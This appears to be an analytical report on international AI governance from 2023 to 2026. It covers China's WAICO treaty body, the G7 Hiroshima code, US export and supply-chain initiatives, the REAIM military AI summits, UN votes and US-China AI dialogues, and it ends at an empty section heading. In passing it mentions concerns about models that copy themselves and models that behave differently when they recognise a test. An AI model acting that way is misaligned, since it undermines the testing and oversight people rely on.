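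On 26 July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The conference issued an action plan the same day. The plan, published by Xinhua as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". Only one of its thirteen points is about safety governance. Most of the others deal with infrastructure, data, energy, industry, open-source software and help for developing countries.

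The proposal then attracted little visible support for almost a year. Vladimir Putin backed it in talks with Xi in February 2026, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ*. But Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* reported that no country formally announced it would join until the signing. In mid-June, a month before the signing, Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) cited a Xinhua report that China was still inviting "all parties" to take part.

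The 29 founding members signed the agreement on 16 July 2026, with Wang Yi acting for China and António Guterres attending, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, mostly through their ambassadors in Beijing: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November the total was 38, about a fifth of the UN's membership.

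The standing committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, ratified the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation on 6 November, according to its *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said China was the first country to ratify it, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). His remarks implied that the organisation was not yet operating.

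Russia's government has also accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so the date may apply only to Russia's own paperwork.

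### What WAICO may do

WAICO rests on a treaty, so it is formally stronger than any AI summit declaration. Its members don't seem to have promised much, though, which makes it easy to join. Sun and Zhou (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, reported for Xinhua that the agreement covers the organisation's purposes, functions, structure, decision-making and membership. They called WAICO a platform for exchange and cooperation, and said that joining would not place "unnecessary" limits on a country's AI development or affect its dealings with third parties.

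Sun and Zhou listed three priorities. The first is to build capacity through training, joint research and technical cooperation. The second is to match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, and to encourage open-source development. The third is to support the UN, including the Global Digital Compact, and to work for a "just and reasonable" system of global governance. Safety is not a separate priority, but the founders included it in the organisation's general purpose of steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

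Other governments' accounts are more specific about standards. The RCC, a regional body of mostly ex-Soviet communications authorities, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software (RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026)). Kazakhstan expected the members to develop common approaches to governance, standards and safe development, for civilian purposes only, according to Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*. The Kazakh government opened the document for public comment until 15 July, the day before its deputy prime minister signed it.

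China's influence over the organisation will depend on who funds it and how its members vote. Neither the foreign ministry's account of the signing nor Sun and Zhou's report gives a budget, a scale of contributions or a voting rule. Sun and Zhou mention sovereign equality, which usually means one vote for each state, but China could still dominate the work if it pays most of the costs and supplies most of the technology.

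China presents WAICO as a complement to the UN. Guterres supported this view by calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative in a speech reported in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His description was generous, because the initiative had pointed to a body discussed within the UN, where China would be one of 193 members. China proposed WAICO's agreement, hosts its headquarters and keeps its treaty records.

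### Who joined and who stayed away

WAICO's first 29 signatories were twelve Asian countries, ten African countries, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and Nicaragua, according to 360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ*. Brazil, South Africa and Senegal hold competitive elections, which weakens the charge that WAICO is a club of autocracies, though critics of Beijing could point to Russia, Belarus, Myanmar and Cuba to make it. Indonesia and Malaysia, two of the larger economies in South-East Asia, also signed.

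Many governments sent representatives to Shanghai but did not sign. Representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference that opened the day after the ceremony, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Attending a conference is a smaller commitment than founding an institution, but some of these governments may join later.

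No G7 country joined. A commentary from Ludovika, a Hungarian university, attributes the American absence to Washington's opposition to AI regulation, and the European Union's to its AI Act, a binding law whose approach it describes as unlikely to be compatible with WAICO. The second explanation is doubtful, because the AI Act is no legal obstacle to joining if membership really places no limits on a country's own policy. European governments more likely did not want to endorse a Chinese institution, or saw no practical gain in joining. The commentary also says that the wider European circle around the Council of Europe is missing, although Serbia, a Council member, signed on the first day.

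Members gave mostly practical reasons for joining. Kazakhstan wanted to learn from other countries' experience and narrow the technological gap. Dmitry Grigorenko, a Russian deputy prime minister, told Interfax that membership would help promote Russian products in foreign markets. He added that Russia is one of the few countries with its own large language models.

### Xi's case at APEC and in Shanghai

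When Xi promoted WAICO at the APEC leaders' meeting on 1 November 2025, he said it could develop international rules for governing AI and make the technology a "public good for the international community", according to Vedomosti's *Россия и Китай подписали соглашение о создании организации в области ИИ* (2026). The priorities officials announced after the signing eight months later include little, if anything, about such rules. Beijing may have scaled back its ambitions in order to attract members, or it may intend to start with training.

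The APEC leaders did not take up the proposal. They adopted an APEC AI Initiative for 2026 to 2030, which covers innovation, capacity-building and investment in AI infrastructure. Both Washington and Beijing could accept that list, which has something for American exporters and for the developing economies that China courts. The initiative is voluntary and contains little about the dangers of advanced AI.

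At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, with the treaty signed, Xi focused on what China could offer, announcing 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars for developing countries and cooperation with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League and the African Union. He wanted AI to be a "symphony" of many countries instead of one country's solo. He also called for humans to keep AI under control and objected to stretching national security to cover AI (InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026)). InfoCom interpreted this objection in the context of American limits on chip sales.

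China chaired APEC in 2026 and hosted its leaders in Shenzhen that November. The chair leads the drafting, but APEC works by consensus, so the United States and Japan could block any mention of WAICO. Only six of APEC's 21 members are known to have signed the WAICO agreement: China, Russia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Brunei and Vietnam.

### The Hiroshima Process

On 30 October 2023, twelve days after Xi announced his initiative and two days before the Bletchley Park summit, the G7 leaders published eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct from their Hiroshima work. The code lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI.

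Most of those actions concern safety and transparency. The G7 asks developers to test their systems before release, including by having people attack them to find weaknesses, and to keep watching for problems afterwards. Developers are asked to look for dangers that include help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves. The G7 also asks them to publish their systems' capabilities and limits, share information about incidents, protect the models against theft and help users recognise AI-generated content.

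The code is voluntary, and companies that ignore it face no penalty. Since 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, has run a scheme in which companies publicly answer a common set of questions about how they apply the code. About twenty organisations took part in the first round. A false or evasive answer could embarrass a company, but the OECD does not inspect companies' models.

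The G7 also set up a wider Friends Group, with 49 countries and regions when Japan launched it in May 2024. Its members support the process but take on no legal duties. China belongs to neither group. The G7 grounded its principles in democracy, human rights and the rule of law, and China could hardly have endorsed that wording as the G7 means it. China did, however, accept a shorter reference to human rights at Bletchley Park.

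### The American plan

The White House published the AI Action Plan three days before Li proposed WAICO. In the plan, the administration told the State and Commerce departments to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. It complained that many of these bodies had proposed burdensome regulation or vague "codes of conduct", and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It told American diplomats to argue for approaches that promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

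The White House named the UN, the G7 and the OECD among the bodies it was criticising. China is not a member of the G7 or the OECD, so its influence cannot be the whole complaint. Washington was also criticising its own allies' work, and the reference to codes of conduct arguably covers the Hiroshima code, which the previous American administration had helped to write. The White House was therefore objecting both to China's presence and to the content of the rules, and the second objection would remain even if China left all of these bodies.

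Trump signed an order on AI exports the same day. It lets groups of American companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications for sale abroad. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. Kratsios was promoting this programme in New Delhi. Buyers would depend on American suppliers for maintenance and upgrades, though they don't have to join anything or endorse any principles. The exporters must obey American law on where chips can go.

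The Action Plan was tougher on allies' trade policy. It urged partner governments to adopt the same export controls as the United States, and it suggested tariffs and other pressure if they sold China what American firms were barred from selling.

The State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains, in December 2025. Early participants included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. They agreed to cooperate on the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres, to reduce excessive dependence on single suppliers, and to keep sensitive technology out of the wrong hands. Their founding declaration is political, creates no treaty obligations and sets no safety standards for AI models.

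| Grouping | Members | Purpose | Binding force | Safety content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | None; a Chinese statement | Principles for governing AI | None | Human control; testing by level of risk |
| WAICO (2026) | 38 signatories | Training, matching suppliers with users, standards | Treaty, with few known duties | In its general purpose; no published safety rules |
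| Hiroshima Process (2023) | G7 and the EU; a wider Friends Group | Conduct of AI developers | Voluntary | Detailed: testing, incidents, security, disclosure |
| American AI export programme (2025) | No members; exporters and buyers | Sales of American systems | Commercial contracts and US export law | Security of the systems sold |
| Pax Silica (2025) | United States and partners | Secure supply chains | Political declaration | None on model behaviour |
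| APEC AI Initiative (2025) | 21 economies, including China and the United States | Innovation, skills, infrastructure | Voluntary | Little |

### Countries in both camps

Several governments have joined WAICO without leaving the institutions that Western governments built. Georgia is the clearest case. In September 2024 it was among the first to sign the Council of Europe's AI convention, whose preamble refers to cooperation with states that "share the same values" (Council of Europe (2024)). The convention, which the Biden administration also signed, is not American-led but is the nearest thing to a treaty of democracies on AI. Less than two years later, Georgia signed the WAICO agreement. Its relations with the EU had worsened in the meantime, and it has had a strategic partnership with China since 2023.

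Kenya founded WAICO with China and also belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in 2024. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to the Global Partnership on AI, which Canada, France and other democracies founded in 2020 and which now works through the OECD. None of the three had to leave the partnership to sign the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Joining both sides' groups is sensible for a government with few chips and few AI researchers, because each side offers training, investment or contacts and neither has so far demanded exclusivity.

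Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI, but the national supercomputer his country opened a year earlier runs on chips from the American company Nvidia.

Pax Silica looks more exclusive. None of the participants named above appears among the known signatories of WAICO. India and the United Arab Emirates are the most notable absentees, because both belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies whose biggest member is China. Most of the other BRICS countries, including Brazil, Russia, South Africa, Ethiopia, Iran and Indonesia, did sign. India has a border dispute with China, and both India and the Emirates want a reliable supply of the most advanced American chips, which matters more to them than a place on a training programme.

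### Are there two systems of rules?

The world is not splitting into two systems of AI rules, because neither side has written rules that developers and governments must obey across its half of the world and that conflict with the other side's. Of the texts compared here, only the Hiroshima code tells developers in any detail how to make advanced AI safer. Companies can ignore it, and the American government, which helped to write it, has since turned against such codes. Xi's initiative contains sound principles on testing and human control, but no procedure for applying them.

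The binding rules on both sides mostly concern trade. American export law restricts who can buy the best chips, and companies that break it can be prosecuted. WAICO's treaty creates an organisation that will arrange training and bring buyers and sellers together. Binding safety rules for AI developers are domestic or regional, and they don't match the split between the two groupings. China requires security assessments of many public chatbots, the EU regulates the most capable models under its AI Act, and the United States has no comparable federal law. The EU and the United States therefore differ widely on binding safety rules, although both take part in the Hiroshima Process.

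The case for a coming split rests on standards and dependence. If WAICO's members harmonise their technical standards around what Chinese companies already make, American products could become harder to sell there, even without a ban. American packages could likewise make Chinese products harder to sell, since a ministry that buys its chips, cloud service and models from one group of firms will find it expensive to switch. By buying the equipment, governments would also adopt the suppliers' choices about privacy, censorship and testing as rules, without debating them.

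WAICO is too new to have made its members choose between the two camps. Chinese officials have said that members may keep working with anyone, and Kenya, Georgia and Kazakhstan could already test that promise. A technical standard that only Chinese systems meet would be evidence against it. American pressure on a buyer to drop Chinese models as a condition of a chip delivery would also undermine it, by making it harder for countries to stay in both camps.

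## The military AI summits: The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

China and the United States both endorsed the outcome of the first REAIM summit on military AI, held in The Hague in February 2023. The United States endorsed the outcome of the second, in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. Neither endorsed the outcome of the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026. Kenya, Senegal and Georgia did, and all three have also signed China's WAICO agreement. The hosts did not invite Russia to any of the summits.

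| Summit | States taking part | Endorsements | United States | China | Human control of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | 80 | 57 | Yes | Yes | Not in the text |
| Seoul, 2024 | Nearly 100 | About 60 | Yes | No | In the text |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 85 | 35 on the day, 45 by July | No | No | Not in the text |

### The Hague and the American declaration

The Dutch government organised the first summit, with South Korea as co-host. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) counted about 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. The Dutch wanted to widen a discussion that had mostly concerned lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. Since 2016 a group of government experts had discussed those weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts certain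 weapons. The group works by consensus, so any state can block a decision.

On the second day, representatives of 80 states met behind closed doors, and 57 states endorsed a Call to Action, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. Reuters put the number of endorsers at more than 60 (Sterling 2023, *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI*). Every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia endorsed it. India, Brazil and South Africa attended but did not endorse it, and neither did Austria. Brazil, South Africa and Austria wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, and may have feared that talk of "responsible" use would distract from one.

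China risked little by endorsing the Call to Action, in which governments agreed to keep talking, build knowledge and share good practices but promised almost nothing specific. Even so, China recommended working through the UN, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. It has recommended the same for civilian AI ever since.

The United States used the same summit to launch its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which Bonnie Jenkins, the American under secretary for arms control, presented in her keynote speech. It contained 12 guidelines. States that joined would review the legality of their systems, make them understandable, build in safeguards and keep appropriate human judgement over their use. Senior officials would oversee the most consequential applications,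 such as weapons. Each state would also publicly describe its commitment and encourage others to join.

China does not appear to have joined the Political Declaration, and neither government seems to have explained why. Just Security was unsure at the time whether Washington was willing to work with China on the declaration's more contentious parts. As at Britain's Bletchley Park summit nine months later, there was a loose text that included China and a more demanding one for partners. The declaration lasted less well than the British testing plan's network of institutes. By July 2026 Washington had suspended its work on the declaration, although the idea had gained considerable support among like-minded states, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

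### Seoul and the nuclear clause

The second REAIM summit took place in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, four months after the civilian AI summit in the same city. Fortune (2024) reported that nearly 100 countries took part, including the United States, China and Ukraine. About 60 endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", which has no legal force, like the Hague text (Lee, in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*).

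Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that the first summit was about creating a shared understanding and that governments were now moving towards action, according to Swissinfo. The Blueprint covered the kinds of risk assessment that armed forces should make and ways for rivals to build confidence in one another. The governments also wanted to stop terrorist groups from using AI to obtain weapons of mass destruction. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, singled out the passages on legal reviews and data handling.

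The most striking addition was a clause on nuclear weapons, quoted by Fortune, in which the governments called on states to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment", meaning their use. "All actions" could cover the warning and planning that come before a launch decision, as well as the decision itself.

China does not seem to have given a reason for staying out. The nuclear clause is an obvious possible reason, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the hosts left it out in 2026 and China still did not endorse the result. GZERO Media (2024) connected China's refusal with an earlier White House account that China had been unwilling to make a commitment on nuclear decisions. But two months after the Seoul summit, Xi reached an understanding with President Biden on keeping humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons,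 and he has since agreed a statement with Trump on human involvement. China may accept such a principle more readily in a deal with Washington than in a text that dozens of other states have helped to write.

### A Coruña

Spain was due to hold the third summit in the second half of 2025 but held it on 4 and 5 February 2026. On the day, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the outcome document, "Pathways to Action", according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, a Reuters report. The same report wrongly leaves China out of the Hague endorsement. The number of endorsements had reached 40 by 26 February, and the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) had 45 names by July.

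The endorsing governments accepted 20 principles. They affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessment, thorough testing, and training for operators. They would share information about how they oversee military AI "where consistent with national security", which lets each government decide how much to reveal.

In some respects the hosts had asked for less than their own advisers recommended. The Dutch had announced a Global Commission on military AI at The Hague, and it published its final report in September 2025. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) compared the commission's five main recommendations with the Pathways document. The document included two of them: basing military AI on ethical principles and international law, and adopting national policies that guarantee human responsibility. It left out the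 other three: a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a central network of experts.

Neither Washington nor Beijing seems to have said publicly why it stayed out. Several delegates and attendees at the summit told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear that their adversaries will not observe them. He said Russia and China were moving very fast.

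### Russia's exclusion

The hosts left Russia out because it had invaded Ukraine, according to Just Security. The German broadcaster DW gave the same reason for Russia's absence from Seoul. The Hague summit closed eight days before the first anniversary of the invasion. Ukraine endorsed the Seoul and A Coruña texts.

Russia's exclusion was narrower than the one Liz Truss had wanted for China at Bletchley Park. The hosts shut Russia out for something it had done and kept the summits open to every other state, whatever its system of government. They do not seem to have defended the decision at length in public. A partial defence is that the Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where Russia has a seat and a vote. Just Security expected them to argue that the summits complement a forum for all states by bringing in companies and researchers.

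Russia has been the main critic. In November 2025 its delegate told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that the Dutch and Korean resolution promoted "an exclusively Western approach" to military AI. He also counted the REAIM summits among its "non-inclusive" formats, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript. At UN talks in Geneva the following June, Russia called the summits "destructive" and an attempt by a narrow group to impose ready-made solutions.

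This complaint has some merit, because rules for AI in war are less useful if a major military power had no part in making them. But an invitation would probably not have won Russia's endorsement, because its delegate also objected to the substance of the resolution. He thought it exaggerated the risks, and argued that AI could make weapons more effective and reduce errors. He also opposed applying human rights law to military AI and giving campaigners, academics and companies a role.

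Russia takes part in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which have not produced agreement on limits. At the November 2026 conference in Geneva, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on rules. After a week the participants agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Campaigners mainly blamed Russian obstruction, and also accused the United States of blocking stronger language. Including Russia made the talks more representative but allowed it to weaken the result. The REAIM hosts avoided that problem, but their texts do not cover Russia's conduct in Ukraine, where the question of military AI is most urgent.

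### Votes at the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea first brought a resolution on military AI to the General Assembly in 2024. The United States voted for it and Russia voted against it. A year later, the Netherlands and South Korea brought a new version, which had 63 co-sponsors and added three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, open to all member states. The Dutch delegate promised a "step by step approach" with no fixed endpoint.

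The First Committee approved the new text on 6 November 2025. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reported 166 votes in favour, while Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* reported 163. Both reported five votes against and five abstentions. The full Assembly adopted the text in December along with two related resolutions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

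| Resolution, December 2025 | For | Against | Abstained | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against | For | Against |
| AI in nuclear command systems | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Abstained | Against |

North Korea, Israel and Burundi also voted against the first of these resolutions. According to Klare, the American delegation explained its vote by saying that the text risked starting down a path towards a global governance regime with "centralized control over a critical technology". That was a large claim to make about three days of informal discussion, but it matches what American officials have said about civilian AI at the UN. The delegation's stated reason does not mention China or authoritarian influence.

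Among the states that abstained, Belarus complained that the sponsors had not defined key terms and wanted to keep the subject in existing forums. Iran thought it too early to say that international law fully applies to AI. It also saw the word "responsible" as a way to restrict other countries, and said that a few states must not monopolise the technology. China has made a similar complaint about exclusive groups, but it voted in favour.

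The committee also voted paragraph by paragraph. It kept two paragraphs that Russia had identified as promoting the REAIM summits and similar meetings, by 146 votes to none and 149 to none, with Russia abstaining on both. The United States did not oppose either paragraph, which supports Just Security's view that Washington is less supportive of REAIM than before but has not rejected it the way it has rejected a UN role in governing AI.

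Mexico proposed the resolution on nuclear command systems, in which the Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of those systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, fifteen months after endorsing the Seoul clause on much the same subject. According to RSIS, no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. RSIS attributes the missing nuclear language in A Coruña to the same reluctance to accept conditions on their arsenals. The mention of eliminating nuclear weapons may also have put these states off. China abstained, even though the vote took place at the UN, the forum it says it prefers.

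The United States stayed away from the informal exchanges in June 2026 (Klare 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). China attended, supported a new UN process and accused the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies. Russia said it could accept a dialogue that worked by consensus and included all the big powers. It proposed the UN Disarmament Commission as the venue, knowing that US opposition had kept the commission from meeting formally that year.

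### Why fewer states endorsed

Governments can endorse a REAIM text after the summit, so the count of 35 from A Coruña understates its eventual support. Support still fell from Seoul, where about 60 states endorsed the text on the day. As a share of attendance, endorsements fell from 71% in The Hague to about 60% in Seoul and 41% in A Coruña, or 53% with the names added by July. These shares are rough because a state can endorse without attending.

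The dispute over engaging China explains little of this. The hosts kept the summits open to China, and no government is on record as refusing to attend or sign for that reason. The number of endorsements also held steady in Seoul, where China withheld its own, so other governments were not waiting for Beijing. China affected the outcome in A Coruña more as a military competitor than as a participant. If Brekelmans was right, some governments hesitated to limit themselves because China and Russia might not do the same, and they would have had the same worry if China had not attended.

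The change of government in Washington is the best explanation for the missing American endorsement. The Biden administration endorsed both the Hague and Seoul texts, voted for the 2024 resolution and promoted a declaration more specific than the Call to Action, so specific wording did not deter it. Under Trump, the United States voted against the follow-up resolution. Two weeks after A Coruña, the Trump administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration alongside China, so it is very unlikely to have declined the military text to avoid appearing alongside Beijing.

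Washington's change of course may also have influenced its allies. Twenty-two of the EU's 27 members are on the Spanish list, but Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland are not. All four border Russia and depend heavily on American protection. They may have avoided the text because Washington had declined it, or to keep their options open against a neighbour that accepts no limits. They may also just have been slow to endorse it. Poland had abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution two months earlier, which suggests it had its own doubts about restrictions.

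Afina's account supports the idea that more precise texts get fewer signatures, but the three summits don't show a simple pattern. The Blueprint was much more specific than the Call to Action and received about as many endorsements. The Pathways document was more concrete about national policies, but it dropped the nuclear clause, the commitment most likely to trouble a major power. Precision can also attract states. Austria did not endorse the vague 2023 text but is on the Spanish list. The General Assembly's military AI resolution, which committed governments only to more discussion, received 167 votes. General Assembly votes are routine, though, whereas endorsing a summit text usually requires a decision at home.

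Unease about concrete limits and uncertainty about the United States probably both influenced most of the missing governments, but nobody has published evidence showing how much each mattered. Support for discussing the subject at the UN has barely changed. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reported almost the same backing for that resolution in October 2026 as the year before.

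Kenya will host the fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027. According to Just Security, the move to Africa could give poorer countries better access to the companies developing the technology. Before Kenya's announcement, RSIS had suggested that any future summit might move away from outcome documents and focus on putting safeguards into practice. If Kenya follows that suggestion, the summit may not produce a new document for China or the United States to decline.

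## Direct talks between Washington and Beijing, 2024 to 2026

Two months after China declined to endorse the Seoul text on military AI, Xi Jinping accepted a narrower version of its nuclear clause in a meeting with President Joe Biden. In 2026, the Trump administration and Beijing agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. By early December, neither government had publicly explained how the warnings would work, and it was unclear whether the round of talks promised for November had taken place.

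### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley Park summit. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and a foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese side. Both governments called the meeting constructive. Washington said it had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and Beijing said it had protested against American restrictions on its AI industry. They issued no joint text and held no second round while Biden was in office.

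The presidents made more progress at the APEC summit in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but did not agree to any inspections. Both governments published the statement in almost the same words. Unlike the Seoul clause, it covers only the decision itself, so armed forces could still have AI analyse warnings of an incoming attack. Neither president conceded much, because neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision.

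### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May 2026. The following week, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said they had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already announced a "protocol" on AI, meant in particular "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models".

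The aim of keeping powerful models away from terrorists and criminals suited both governments, since it need not limit what either state does with its own models. It was also topical, because Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from public release for fear that hackers would exploit it. The two countries were otherwise at odds over AI. The White House had recently accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and Beijing had blocked Meta's purchase of a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents.

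Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, expected the talks to cover broader topics than in 2024. He suggested that discussing difficult subjects such as chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. The Chinese delegation had raised the American restrictions at the Geneva AI talks.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent next met Chinese vice premier He Lifeng on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. The two lead their governments' trade negotiations. Bessent said afterwards that the talks had focused on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered the AI discussions in one sentence.

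On 24 September the Chinese commerce ministry described this meeting as the first AI dialogue between the two countries, held within their trade consultations (CCTV, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026). Diplomats and security officials had handled the Geneva talks, whereas this dialogue was led by trade negotiators, who meet often and have their presidents' attention. But they could be tempted to trade a safety promise for a tariff cut.

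Xi's state visit to Washington followed, and on 25 September the White House announced the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese government published almost the same two sentences a day later, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), though the Americans promised the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese "in November".

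The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News. Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails to AI at the time because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, reported that the negotiators had run out of time in September and left the details to the next round. In its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a person involved on the Chinese side described three possible lines of work. The two sides could agree on how to classify and grade AI risks. They could settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if a side failed to report. They could also give more countries a say. The third item fits Beijing's usual interest in broad participation, but most of the list is practical.

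On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked when the US-China AI dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026). Her answer suggests that trade officials were still in charge of the dialogue.

American specialists had modest hopes. At a Brookings discussion on 6 October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment hoped for something "short of cooperation" but better than unbridled competition. He thought engineers from both countries could compare methods for containing models during tests and for testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said that arms control was the wrong framework for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack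 the data such negotiations need (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a separate panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, according to VOA.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent set out the American agenda on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two governments to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted him as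 saying "we have begun that important work" at Trump's direction.

The offer on testing is notable because the United States and its partners had agreed on their testing plan at Bletchley Park without China. Exchanging methods is a smaller step than sharing results, but it still concerns what developers should do before they release a model, and Washington had refused to discuss common rules on that subject at the UN. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in the Chinese magazine Caixin, argues that the two governments should take up this subject next.

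Two days after the speech, China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused the Americans of contradicting themselves by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports to China. The editors still wanted the dialogue to go ahead.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Xi had greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012 (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). After the meeting Trump told Fox News that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". At a White House press conference on 20 November he spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*), but he does not seem to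 have said what they were.

### Whether the November round took place

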